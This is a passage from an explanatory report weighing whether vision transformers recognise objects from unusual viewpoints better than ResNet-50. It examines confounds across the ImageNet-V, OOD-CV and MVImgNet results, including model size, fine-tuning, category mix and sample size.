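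Random views avoid the selection problem. On these views, ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.5% of the pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 54.0%, although ViT-B/16 had been slightly less accurate on ordinary views (79.3% against 80.7%). The 6.5-point difference in error rates is a little over two standard errors under the assumptions above. Ruan and colleagues found a much larger gap between Swin-B and ResNet-50 in their 2023 random-view tests. However, the advantage doesn't extend to every transformer, since ViT-B/16 scored slightly below ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V itself.

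Model size is a more serious problem for the claim about architecture. The two highest-scoring models on ImageNet-V are the largest versions of their designs tested, and larger models of the same design tended to score higher. Zhao and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. Training also differs, since ResNet-50 learned from category labels from the start and MAE did not.

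Fine-tuning may have narrowed the gap on OOD-CV. Zhao and colleagues trained both networks further on the same 8,532 pictures, after which the networks chose among only ten categories. The ImageNet-V classifiers had no such training and chose among 1,000 categories. Further training on a small set of pictures could weaken any advantage a transformer gained from its earlier training, and having only ten categories could make that advantage harder to detect.

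OOD-CV is also a milder test. Unusual poses lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points on OOD-CV, while ImageNet-V leaves more room for models to differ because ResNet-50 scored more than 50 points lower on it than on natural views. With the 517 pose photographs that Zhao and colleagues collected, each model's accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a real difference of a few points between models could go unnoticed.

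The datasets also contain different objects. OOD-CV has ten categories, mostly vehicles and furniture, while ImageNet-V includes hot dogs, hammers and a teddy bear. In the MVImgNet tests by Lilova and colleagues, models lost little accuracy on new views of durians and broccoli but lost the most on beds, sinks, coat racks and guitar stands. If models are weak on different categories, changing the mix of categories can change their ranking.

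Several transformers recognise objects from the viewpoints in ImageNet-V better than ResNet-50 does, and the way the views were selected explains little of their lead. The evidence doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. To test that, researchers could train a transformer and a convolutional network of equal size on the same data, then compare them on random views of the same objects before and after fine-tuning.
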